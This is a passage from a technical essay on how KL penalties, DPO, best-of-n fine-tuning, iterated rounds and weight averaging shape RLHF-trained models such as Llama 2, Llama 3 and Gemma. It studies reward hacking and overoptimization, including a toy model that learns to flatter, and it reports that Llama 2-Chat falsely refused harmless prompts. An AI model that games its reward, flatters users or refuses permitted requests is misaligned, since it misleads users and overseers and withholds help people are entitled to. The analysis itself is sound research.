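The original attribution is still defensible. Jan Leike, an InstructGPT author, said that the highly rated samples in FeedME came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. If some of those models had gone through RLHF and already had these habits, text-davinci-002 could have learned them by imitation. OpenAI reported in 2026 that habits had spread through training data in this way among its own models.

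This makes RLHF a possible cause, but there is no evidence that it was the actual one. Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, which could have been RLHF models, models trained only on human demonstrations, or earlier FeedME models. Text-davinci-003 also lacks the 97 habit, which is slight evidence against RLHF as the cause, although the two models may also have differed in their data.

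Supervised training alone could also have produced the narrowness. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes through the demonstrations because contractors preferred the results, even though overfitting began after one pass. Karouzos and colleagues give a clearer example because they could compare the stages directly. One line of Olmo 3 models learned to reason step by step from the outputs of two teacher models, while the other trained on a broader mix of sources.

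| Olmo 3 line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teachers | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Broader sources | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. Both lines ended about equally narrow, but they lost diversity at different stages. Reinforcement learning had little effect on the average in either line. It used no KL penalty, and its reward came from automatic checks instead of human preferences, so the result is weak evidence of how much classic RLHF would narrow a model. But someone who saw only the two finished models could not have told which stage narrowed each one.

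If RLHF models generated most of the samples used to train text-davinci-002, and it picked up their tendencies, the original attribution would be partly right but still wouldn't support a claim about a KL budget. The penalty would have limited how far those earlier models moved from their own reference models, but it would not have constrained text-davinci-002, which had a different base and was trained on samples that contractors had filtered. A strong tendency in text-davinci-002 could come from a weak penalty on the earlier models, the contractors' choice of samples, or too many passes through the data.

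The people who studied text-davinci-002 had better evidence than most users of an assistant have today. The API gave them the probabilities of the model's likeliest next words, and they could also query its base model. With enough work they could have estimated the KL divergence between the two, but that estimate would have combined the effects of every stage after the base model. They still misjudged whether OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train text-davinci-002, so they could not tell from its outputs whether there had been a KL penalty, let alone infer its size.

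## Llama 2-Chat: repeated rounds and best-of-n sampling

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives a KL coefficient for each size of Llama 2-Chat, the open chat models Meta released in July 2023, so we don't have to infer from the outputs whether training included a KL penalty. But the penalty applied to only one stage of the pipeline, and Meta trained the models in several rounds, so we can't tell from a coefficient for one stage of one round how far the final model ended up from the SFT model.

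### Five versions and two training methods

Meta's researchers began with SFT, for which they collected 27,540 human-written examples. They then put most of their effort into collecting comparisons, in which contractors wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model, and chose the better one. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches and used them, along with public datasets, to train one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

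As the chat model improved, its responses became less like the ones the reward models had been trained on. So before each new round of tuning, the researchers collected comparisons of the latest model's responses and used them to train better reward models. They named the successive chat models RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

Up to V4, the Llama 2 researchers relied entirely on fine-tuning with best-of-n samples, which they call rejection sampling. They generated several answers to each prompt with the latest 70-billion-parameter model, kept the one that the best available reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on the selected answers, much as in SFT. The smaller models were trained on the 70B model's selected answers rather than on their own. After V4, the researchers added PPO, starting from the model they had just fine-tuned on best-of-n samples.

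Two other methods trained the model on its own answers. Ghost Attention, which Meta added after V3, taught the model to keep following an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" throughout a conversation. In safety context distillation, Meta added an instruction to be safe and responsible to risky prompts, then trained the model to give the resulting answers without that instruction.

| Stage | What the model learned from | KL penalty |
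|---|---|---|
| SFT | Human-written examples | None described |
| Best-of-n fine-tuning | The 70B model's highest-scoring answers | None described |
| PPO | Scores from the two reward models | β = 0.01 for 7B and 13B, 0.005 for 34B and 70B |
| Ghost Attention | Answers written under a standing instruction | None described |
| Safety context distillation | Answers written under a safety instruction | None described |

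Anthropic had already trained an assistant in repeated rounds, updating its reward models and chat models about once a week with new human feedback (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). According to Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*), Anthropic restarted from the SFT model every round. A KL budget is easy to interpret in that design if the penalty also measures distance from the SFT model, because the KL divergence in the last round is then the final model's total distance from the SFT model.

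It is less clear where Meta's rounds started. In a passage about sampling temperature, Touvron and colleagues mention "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version", where "base model" could mean the pretrained model or the SFT model. Even if the weights were reset each time, each new version still learned from answers that earlier versions had generated.

### Which model was the reference?

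Touvron and colleagues say that the PPO penalty measured divergence from the "original policy", but they don't specify which model that was. They followed a recipe from OpenAI's earlier work on summarization, which used the SFT model as both the starting point for PPO and the reference for the penalty. In Llama 2-Chat's later rounds, PPO started from a model already fine-tuned on best-of-n samples. The "original policy" could be that model or the earlier SFT model. If it was the best-of-n model, the penalty did not limit the changes that best-of-n fine-tuning had already made.

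The reward scale is better documented. The researchers rescaled the combined reward to a mean of zero and a variance of one before subtracting the penalty, so the coefficients apply to standard deviations of reward and are very small on that scale. If one response scored a standard deviation higher than another, training to the exact optimum would multiply the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by e¹⁰⁰ with β = 0.01 and by e²⁰⁰ with β = 0.005.

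As with InstructGPT, a real run would stop well short of such an optimum. Meta trained for 200 to 400 PPO iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. The learning rate, the number of updates and the stopping rule probably limited the KL divergence at least as much as the coefficient did. Meta does not give the KL distance any model reached in its description of PPO.

### Why fine-tuning on best-of-n samples has no coefficient

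Best-of-n fine-tuning uses the ordinary loss for imitating text, which has no KL term and so no β to report. The number of samples, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data still affect how far the model moves. Meta plots the highest reward among up to 100 samples per prompt, but doesn't say in its description of the method how many samples it used in training.

Even with that number, the best-of-n formula would not give the final model's KL distance. The formula gives an upper bound on how far the selected answers are from the model that generated them. A model trained on those answers may reproduce them only partly, or extend a pattern in them to prompts that were not in the training data.

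Meta also sampled under different conditions from those the formula assumes. It got the highest rewards from an RLHF version of the model at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, which make unusual answers more likely. Answers sampled at these temperatures differ from the model's normal output even before any selection.

The source of the answers also changed. Through V3, the researchers used only answers from the preceding version, and V3 was worse than earlier versions at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines. They then added the best answers from all earlier versions, which they say fixed the problem. Because this mixture came from several models, the formula has no single reference model for a model trained on it.

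The formula does not apply to the smaller models. With n = 1 there is no selection and the formula gives zero, but training the 7B model on the 70B model's answers would still move it toward the larger model.

Over repeated rounds, the distances moved in each round don't add up to the total distance from the original model. Suppose the reward never changes and each new model reproduces the selected answers perfectly. Choosing the best of 16 answers that are each already the best of 16 is equivalent to choosing the best of 256 from the original model. By the formula, each round moves the model 1.84 nats, but after two rounds it is 4.55 nats from the start. After four rounds, the model behaves like best-of-65,536 and is about 10.1 nats from the start, although the four separate figures add up to only 7.3.

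### What a refreshed reference does

Reinforcement learning rounds compound in a similar way if each one measures KL divergence from a newer model. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) contrasts this with using a fixed reference, which amounts to a search in every round for the best model near the original one. When the reference is updated, the penalty limits each step, but the model can keep moving away from the original.

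Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out how much the penalty weakens. Suppose the reward stays the same and every round reaches its optimum. The first round reweights each response by exp(r/β), and the second reweights the result by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds,

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(k·r(y)/β)

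where π₀ is the model before the first round. This is exactly the optimum of a single round with coefficient β/k. Ten rounds at β = 0.5 therefore allow as much change as one round at β = 0.05.

Take the poem example again, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5. If the developers replace the reference after every round, the figures are:

| Rounds | Flattering share | KL in this round | Sum of the rounds | KL from the original model | Equivalent single β |
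|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.41 nats | 0.41 nats | 0.41 nats | 0.5 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.36 nats | 0.77 nats | 1.58 nats | 0.25 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.09 nats | 0.86 nats | 2.15 nats | 0.17 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.01 nats | 0.87 nats | 2.28 nats | 0.125 |

The model now flatters nearly every time, and its KL distance from the original is close to the maximum of 2.30 nats. But someone who saw only the fourth round's figure might conclude that the penalty had kept the model almost exactly where it started.

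The rounds don't add up because KL divergence is an average over the trained model's own responses, and those change. In the first round, the flattering answer became about 4.5 times as likely, a log ratio of 1.5 nats. That ratio counts toward 45% of the responses when we measure the first round by itself. After the second round the model flatters 86% of the time, so the same ratio counts toward 86% of them. For two converged rounds with the same reward, the exact relation is

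KL(π₂‖π₀) = KL(π₁‖π₀) + KL(π₂‖π₁) + (E₂[r] − E₁[r])/β

where E₁[r] and E₂[r] are the average rewards after each round. The last term here is about 0.82 nats, which accounts for the difference between 0.77 and 1.58, allowing for rounding. It is positive whenever the second round raises the reward further.

There are also designs between a fixed and a fully refreshed reference. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalize divergence from both the original model and the current one. They prove that the two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty measured from a blend of the two models, proportional to

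π₀(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α)

where π_t is the current model and α is the weight on the original. If the reward is constant and every round converges, the formula implies that the equivalent single coefficient falls toward αβ instead of zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the poem model would settle at 86% flattery however many rounds followed. In He and colleagues' tests on helpfulness prompts, an AI judge preferred PPO with the double penalty to standard PPO in 58.5% of comparisons.

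### When the reward changes between rounds

Meta trained new reward models as it collected comparisons, so the β/k rule would not describe Llama 2-Chat even if every PPO round had converged and used a refreshed reference. With a different reward in each round, the optimum after k rounds is

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp((r₁(y) + … + r_k(y))/β)

If each round reaches its optimum and uses the previous round's model as its reference, k rounds with KL coefficient β produce the same model as one round with coefficient β/k and the average of the k rewards. The final model therefore reflects every reward model used, including ones the developers have since replaced. Averaging dilutes an error found in only one reward model, but a bias they all share, such as scoring flattery highly, keeps its full strength while the KL penalty weakens.

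Later rounds can also undo earlier ones. Suppose the developers notice the flattery after the first round and reverse the reward, so that honesty earns 1 and flattery 0. The second round moves the model 0.29 nats from the first round's result and returns it to exactly 10% flattery. The two rounds total 0.70 nats, but the final model is zero nats from the original.

### Repeated rounds with fresh feedback

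Refreshing the reference loosens the penalty, while refreshing the reward model should make the reward harder to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and his coauthors estimate the benefit by extending their reinforcement learning curve for the gold score, R = d(a − b·log d) with d = √KL. They divide the distance into k equal rounds and assume that the curve starts afresh each time. Each round then contributes (d/k)·(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

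R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The gain is larger by b·d·log k than in a single round over the same distance. This improvement comes entirely from delaying the decline that b describes. Random noise in the scores lowers a, and repeated rounds do not offset that.

The formula also implies that k rounds multiply the KL distance at the peak by k² and the gain there by k. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, one round peaks at 7.4 nats with a gain of 1.4 standard deviations, while four rounds would peak at 118 nats with a gain of 5.4. The gain can't keep growing this way indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short.

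It assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, although a new reward model may be better than the last, or may face responses that are harder to judge. It also assumes that the square roots of the KL distances add up. They tested neither assumption. In the poem example, the second assumption works well for two rounds, predicting 1.54 nats against a true value of 1.58. For four rounds it predicts 2.72 nats, more than the 2.30 nats needed for complete flattery.

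Wolf and colleagues ran repeated rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that they had trained to follow instructions, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters, and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

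Overoptimization shrank with each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances, and the proxy and gold scores were much closer. Most methods improved little after the third round, and every method still overoptimized slightly after the fourth.

Training each reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked best. Using only the newest preferences, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, helped less. When the reward models were small, averaging those from different rounds did not match pooling the data, but some ways of combining larger reward models came close.

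Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by starting every round from the SFT model. When they continued from the previous round's model, each round began at a large KL distance from the SFT model, and damage from earlier rounds persisted. These models overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Models that started from the SFT model with the same kind of preference data improved every round.

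A compromise is to start each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights. In tests, this improved steadily but did not catch up with restarting from the SFT model within four rounds, and it could not recover the most badly overoptimized runs. Restarting, however, discards earlier progress and limits how much the model can eventually improve.

The KL coefficient in these experiments was only 0.0001, so they provide more evidence about fresh data and starting points than about the KL penalty. Like the original gold-model study, they also cannot show whether the gold model's preferences are wrong. Fresh feedback corrects a reward model's errors in predicting what raters prefer, but it does not correct any preference the raters have for flattery.

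### Resetting the reference in practice

By the β/k rule, refreshing the reference should have the same effect as starting with a smaller coefficient. Ackermann and colleagues tested this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They kept the reward model fixed and normally replaced the reference with the current model every 200 training steps.

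In one comparison, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, either with resets and β = 0.3 or with a fixed reference and β = 0.06. According to the rule, the two should match after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar by step 1,200, but the gold score was much higher with resets. No fixed coefficient they tried did as well. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering β over time, so that each round had the same ideal optimum as with resets. This helped but did not close the gap.

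The rule describes where training would end if every round reached its exact optimum, but not the path a real run takes or which of many high-scoring models it produces. Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets lead training toward solutions where small changes to the model's weights have little effect on the reward, and that reward models tend to be more accurate there. In their runs, the proxy's errors decreased late in each round, after the reward had stopped rising.

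The advantage did not hold in every case. The table shows how often the trained models' responses beat each dataset's reference responses. The gold model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1 nano judged the answers to instructions.

| Task and model | Fixed reference | Reset reference |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
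| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets helped a great deal in three of the four summarization settings and made little difference or did slightly worse elsewhere. In a repeat of the whole process for the 1.5B model on instructions, resets won clearly with the most accurate reward model but not with the weaker ones. A larger total KL distance can therefore accompany better quality, even when the reward model stays the same. These results don't carry over directly to Llama 2-Chat, since Meta updated its reward models and may never have refreshed its reference model.

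### Signs of reward exploitation in Llama 2-Chat

To check for overoptimization, Meta scored successive versions of the chat model with both its own reward models and a more general one trained on public preference data. If the chat model had been exploiting Meta's reward models, the two sets of scores should have diverged. Touvron and colleagues saw no divergence and suggest that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it. They also credit the KL penalty with making PPO more stable and reducing reward hacking, but they do not report a comparison that separates the penalty's effect from that of the updates.

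Meta's reward models gave Llama 2-Chat a larger advantage over ChatGPT than other judges did. GPT-4 still preferred the latest version more than 60% of the time. On a separate set of about 4,000 prompts, human raters preferred the 70B model to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, so it won just over half of the comparisons that weren't ties. Mild overoptimization could produce this pattern, but so could a reward model biased toward the style of its training data. The human raters also saw different prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable.

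The clearest unwanted behavior that Meta measured was refusing harmless requests. Llama 2-Chat sometimes refused a harmless prompt because a single word made it look dangerous. One test prompt asked for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a candy. The false refusal rate was about 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts but much higher on 210 prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous. Both rates rose as Meta added safety data while keeping the amount of helpfulness data constant.

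Applying safety context distillation to harmless prompts also made the model refuse more of them. The researchers therefore used it only on risky prompts and kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

PPO may have contributed through its reward. The safety score replaced the helpfulness score for prompts that Meta had marked as risky and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, about one in nine answers below that threshold was safe. PPO could therefore penalize a harmless, useful answer and favor a refusal. How often it did so would depend on the prompts as well as on how far the model moved.

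## Llama 3 and Gemma: direct preference optimization and model merging

Meta trained its Llama 3 chat models in repeated rounds with best-of-n sampling, as it had for Llama 2-Chat. But it replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of responses that people have compared, and it averaged the weights of several trained models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a DPO coefficient of β = 0.1. This is hard to compare with the KL coefficients of 0.02 for InstructGPT and 0.005 to 0.01 for Llama 2-Chat, because DPO never computes a KL divergence during training and averaging changes the model again afterward.

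Google's open Gemma models combine reinforcement learning with more elaborate kinds of averaging, and Google gives no KL coefficient in its descriptions of their post-training.

### Six rounds of Llama 3

In each of six rounds, Meta collected new comparisons. Two different models answered each prompt, and annotators chose the better response and rated how strongly they preferred it. Sometimes they edited the chosen response to improve it. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons it had so far and used it to pick the best of about 10 to 30 responses from the latest chat model. By the best-of-n formula, the KL divergence between the selected responses and the model that wrote them is at most 1.4 to 2.4 nats.

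The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected responses, along with synthetic examples and a small amount of human-curated data. Finally, they applied DPO to the resulting model, mainly using the newest comparisons. They had also tried PPO, but DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

Each round of SFT started from the pretrained model, so behavior could pass from one round to the next only through the training data. DPO normally uses the SFT model it starts from as the reference, so the reference probably changed every round.

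Some visible traits of the final models came from editing the data. In the early rounds, the researchers noticed too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in their training examples, so they removed some of these examples and rebalanced others. In later rounds, they used system prompts to give the best-of-n candidates a suitable tone and format. If Llama 3 rarely apologizes without reason, the changes to the training examples explain this more directly than the value of β does.

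### Where the KL term went

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the KL-penalized optimum, in which the best policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z

If we know the optimal policy and the reference model, we can recover the reward of any response, up to the constant β·log Z.

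A reward model represents the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ as σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Both responses answer the same prompt, so β·log Z is the same for both and cancels:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β·[log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))])

This equation predicts the rater's choice from the probabilities of two language models, with no separate reward. DPO replaces π* with the model in training, π, and adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. If y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one, the loss for that pair is

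−log σ(β·[log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))])

The direct preference optimization loss keeps the reference model and β but has no KL divergence term. It uses only the difference between the log ratios of two responses in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence averages the log ratio over the trained model's own responses.

If the comparisons covered every possible response and training reached the exact optimum, DPO would produce the same model as KL-penalized reinforcement learning. But real datasets contain only a few responses to each prompt, and the loss doesn't directly limit how the probabilities of other responses change.

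DPO can make both responses in a pair less likely. Suppose the winner's log probability falls by 10 nats and the loser's by 32. The gap shifts by 22 nats in the winner's favor, so the loss improves, but the winner is now about 22,000 times less likely. The lost probability has gone to responses that no rater compared.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* addresses this problem by adding a second term to the loss, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the model for giving the winning response a high probability. It also excludes formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, from the loss because including them seemed to make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

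### What β = 0.1 sets

If a share p of raters prefer the first of two responses, the DPO loss is lowest when the gap between the two log ratios is

logit(p)/β = log(p/(1 − p))/β

For a 90% preference and β = 0.1, the gap is about 22 nats, so training multiplies the odds in favor of the preferred response by about 3.5 billion. The loss treats rewards as log odds of a rater's preference, so the developers have no reward scale to choose, unlike in PPO, and a given β always implies the same gap for the same preference.

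But the KL distance depends on where the model started. The table shows the result for a prompt with two possible answers, a 90% preference for the first, and β = 0.1.

| Preferred answer before training | Preferred answer after training | Gap in log ratios | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 22 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 22 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 22 nats | 2.30 nats |
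| One in a million | Over 99.9% | 22 nats | 13.8 nats |

When the two answers start out equally likely, the KL can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large the gap becomes. Most of the 22 nats come from making the losing answer extremely rare, and an answer the model almost never gives adds almost nothing to the average.

A gap of 22 nats can build up from small differences across a response. Responses in Llama 3's preference data had a mean length of 284 tokens, so the gap comes to less than 0.08 nats per token on average.

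The term that Meta added to the loss also changes the gap. Minimizing that term alone would make the model's probability of giving each answer match how often that answer wins, which is 90% of the time for the preferred one. If the term applies to the log probability of the whole response and the two answers start out equally likely, the best gap for the combined loss is about 8.5 nats instead of 22. The KL is about 0.69 nats in both cases. So for Llama 3, knowing that β = 0.1 is not enough to calculate even the gap unless we also know exactly how Meta calculated the added term.

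### When raters all agree

The target gap grows without limit as agreement among raters approaches 100%. At β = 0.1, a 99% preference implies a gap of 46 nats and a 99.9% preference implies 69. If everyone prefers the same response, no finite gap is large enough, and the loss keeps falling as the losing response's probability approaches zero. Increasing β does not help, because the target gap is infinite at any β.

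Azar and colleagues made this criticism in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). They pointed out that it also applies when raters would disagree, because datasets are small. If only one person compares a pair of responses, the recorded preference is 100%, even if four in ten other people would have chosen the other response.

Llama 3's DPO training used only pairs in which the annotator rated the winner "better" or "significantly better". Excluding closer calls probably made the labels more reliable, but it also left preferences that were closer to certain. As with PPO in Llama 2-Chat, other training settings may have limited the model's movement more than β did for many pairs.

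A separate reward model can have the same problem, since its loss also improves as the scores of a winner and a loser move apart. In practice, its training usually ends with finite scores, and a KL penalty can then limit how far the language model moves from the reference model to increase its score. DPO has no such intermediate step. Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which instead trains toward a gap of 1/(2τ), where τ plays the role of β. With τ = 0.1, the target for a unanimous preference is 5 nats.

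### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO can overoptimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the 2024 study that found a reliance on length at small KL budgets, reports experiments with DPO, IPO and a third method that also learns directly from pairs. As the KL distance from the reference grew, response quality rose and then fell, much as in OpenAI's gold-model experiment. Quality often began to fall before the models had finished one pass through the data.

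A model trained with DPO can overoptimize because the log ratio between its probabilities and the reference model's acts as an implicit reward. DPO fits this reward to a limited set of preference pairs, so the reward can be wrong about other responses, just as a separate reward model can. Fitting the reward also changes the model's behavior, so developers cannot test the reward first.

The study used much smaller models than Llama 3, so it does not show that Llama 3 overoptimized. Its results mean that to judge whether Llama 3 did, we would need to know when training stopped as well as the value of β. Meta's description of DPO gives the learning rate and β, but no KL distance.

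### How averaging changes the distance

At each of the reward model, SFT and DPO stages, Meta averaged the weights of trained models from experiments that used different data or settings. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point can often be averaged without losing performance, although averaging unrelated neural networks would normally produce nonsense.

A standard approximation shows what this does to KL. If fine-tuning changes a model's weights by a small amount δ, then, as Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, write it,

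KL ≈ ½·δᵀFδ

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's response probabilities are to each change in the weights. The KL grows with the square of the change, so moving the weights halfway back to the start cuts it to about a quarter.

The poem example gives nearly the same result. With a reward gap of 2 and β = 0.5, training raises flattery from 10% to 86%, at a KL of 1.58 nats. If moving the weights halfway back also moves the log odds of flattery halfway back, the merged model flatters 45% of the time and its KL is 0.41 nats, or 26% of the KL before merging. Training with β = 1 would have produced the same model, although the actual run used β = 0.5.

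The approximation becomes less accurate over longer distances. If training had continued until the model flattered 98% of the time, going halfway back would reduce the KL from 2.15 to 1.00 nats, which is closer to half than to a quarter.

The effect of averaging separate training runs also depends on how similar the runs are. Suppose two runs start from the same model and each ends at a KL divergence of 4 nats from it. If both changed the weights in the same way, their average is also 4 nats from the start. If their changes are unrelated, so that neither alters the other's effect on KL, the average is only about 2 nats from the start. Averaging therefore weakens changes particular to one run but keeps changes the runs share, such as flattery learned from the same preference data.

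### WARP: three kinds of averaging

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, built a training method at Google DeepMind around these effects. It uses averaging at three points.

During each reinforcement learning run, the KL penalty measures distance from a moving average of the model's recent weights instead of from the SFT model. After every step, the reference becomes 99% of the old reference and 1% of the current model. The researchers then merge two or more runs that differ only in the order of their prompts. They use spherical interpolation, which preserves the size of the changes by following an arc between them instead of a straight line. Finally, they move the merged model back toward the starting point, usually keeping 30% of the change, and begin the next iteration from the result.

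For two runs with unrelated changes, each 4 nats from the start, the quadratic approximation gives these distances:

| Model | Change from the starting weights | Approximate KL from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Either run | δ₁ or δ₂ | 4 nats |
| Ordinary average | (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 | 2 nats |
| Spherical merge | (δ₁ + δ₂)/√2 | 4 nats |
| 30% of the way to the spherical merge | 0.3·(δ₁ + δ₂)/√2 | 0.36 nats |

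The experiments roughly agreed with this calculation. The weight changes from separate runs were almost perpendicular to one another. Ordinary averaging reduced the KL, while spherical merging raised it slightly and increased the reward. Moving the weights back toward their starting values reduced the KL proportionally more than the reward. This may be because, under the approximation, a small weight change affects the reward in proportion to its size and the KL in proportion to the square of its size.

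The final model's KL therefore depends on the 30% setting at least as directly as on the KL coefficient β. After training, a developer can choose a different point between the starting model and the merged one without changing β.

### A reference that follows the model

The moving average also changes what β does during a run. With an update rate of 1%, the original SFT weights make up less than 1% of the reference after 500 steps. Ramé and colleagues trained for 9,000 steps in the first iteration, so for most of the run the penalty measured distance from a much later model than the SFT model.

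With a fixed reference, the penalty pulls the model back harder as it moves away, until the pull balances the reward. A moving reference follows the model instead. Zhang and Ba analyze a case in which the push from the reward and the sensitivity of the model barely change over many steps. Their equations imply that the model settles at a constant distance ahead of its moving average, and both continue to move. Compared with a run without a penalty, the speed of this movement is

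μ/(μ + αβλ)

where μ is the update rate of the reference, α is the learning rate, and λ is the sensitivity of the KL to changes in that direction. Increasing β slows the model down, but it does not set a final distance from the SFT model.

The WARP experiments show the difference. They used a version of Gemma with about 7 billion parameters and plotted the reward model's score, where higher is better:

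| Reference for the penalty | β | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | KL reached 200 nats after about 1,000 steps |
| SFT model | 0.1 | Reward leveled off at about −0.62 |
| SFT model | 0.01 | Reward leveled off at about −0.46 |
| Moving average | 0.1 | Reward rose above both, at a higher KL |

The same coefficient of 0.1 was too restrictive with one reference and allowed the highest rewards with the other.

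OpenAI's gold-model experiment showed that a higher reward at a given KL does not prove higher quality. Ramé and colleagues could not check their results against a gold model, because they trained with their largest reward model and had no stronger one to evaluate with. They acknowledge that the reward model's scores are reliable only near the SFT model.

The WARP paper compared the finished models' responses with those of other models. On a scale where "better" counts as 1 and "slightly better" as 0.5, the WARP model's average advantage over the open model Mixtral was 0.18 after three iterations, compared with 0.08 for the released Gemma 1.1 model of the same size. Two more iterations brought no improvement. WARP also raised accuracy on grade-school math problems from 55.6% to 66.8%, so at least some of the gain was probably real.

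Researchers have since used moving references to train models on automatically checked answers. Zhang and Ba used one, along with a better way of estimating KL, to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad problems from 50.8% to 53.9%. Because they made both changes at once, this headline result does not show how much the moving reference contributed.

### Averaging compared with a KL penalty

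In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested whether model averaging does the job of a KL penalty better than the penalty itself. The "alignment tax" is the loss of other abilities during RLHF. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then trained it to be helpful and harmless by repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own best-of-n responses. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily declined, while common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined.

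The researchers tried several ways to limit the damage. They stopped training early, penalized changes to the weights, trained only a small set of added parameters, and penalized changes in the model's outputs. They also averaged the weights from before and after RLHF in different proportions. All these methods preserved abilities but lowered reward somewhat, and averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every case. They reached a similar conclusion when they compared averaging with a KL penalty in PPO.

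Averaging different layers in different proportions worked even better. Averaging the layers near the input, which process basic features of language, improved both the reward and the other abilities. A single KL coefficient can't be set separately for each layer, because it applies to the model's output probabilities as a whole.

The study is good evidence that a model can retain its earlier abilities without a strong KL penalty. It is weaker evidence about reward exploitation, because Lin and colleagues measured success by a learned reward and the loss of earlier abilities by standard tests.

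### What the Gemma reports disclose

The post-training methods differ considerably across Google's four main reports on its Gemma models. The first, *Gemma* (2024), describes SFT followed by RLHF with a "novel reinforcement learning algorithm" that it does not specify. To reduce reward hacking, Google used a stronger model to compare Gemma's responses with those of baseline models and chose training settings based on the results. This safeguard could work with or without a KL penalty.

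*Gemma 2* (2024) used a similar algorithm but a reward model about ten times as large as the model being trained. Larger reward models are harder to overoptimize, so this alone might make exploitation rarer. The researchers also averaged the models from each phase of training and from runs with different settings. If Gemma 2 shows few signs of reward exploitation, the cause could be any combination of the larger reward model, the averaging, and an undisclosed KL penalty.

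Much of Gemma 2's behavior also came from a larger teacher model, which wrote most of the responses for SFT. The researchers then trained Gemma 2 to match the teacher's probabilities on Gemma 2's own responses. A KL penalty measured from the SFT model would tend to preserve any bad behavior Gemma 2 had learned from the teacher.

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) names its methods more precisely. After distillation from a large teacher model, Google applied reinforcement learning based on improved versions of BOND, WARM and WARP. BOND trains a model to produce in one attempt the kind of response that best-of-n sampling would select. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) proposed WARM as a defense against reward hacking. It averages the weights of several reward models to make scores more reliable when responses change during training or human preferences are inconsistent.

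Gemma 3's rewards also included the results of running code and checking math answers. Google doesn't describe its improvements to the three methods, and its account of instruction tuning gives no KL coefficient, reference or distance. We could reasonably guess that any KL penalty used a moving reference, as in WARP, but the settings in the WARP paper come from experiments on an earlier Gemma model and may not apply to Gemma 3.

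The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Its instruction-tuning section doesn't mention KL or merging.

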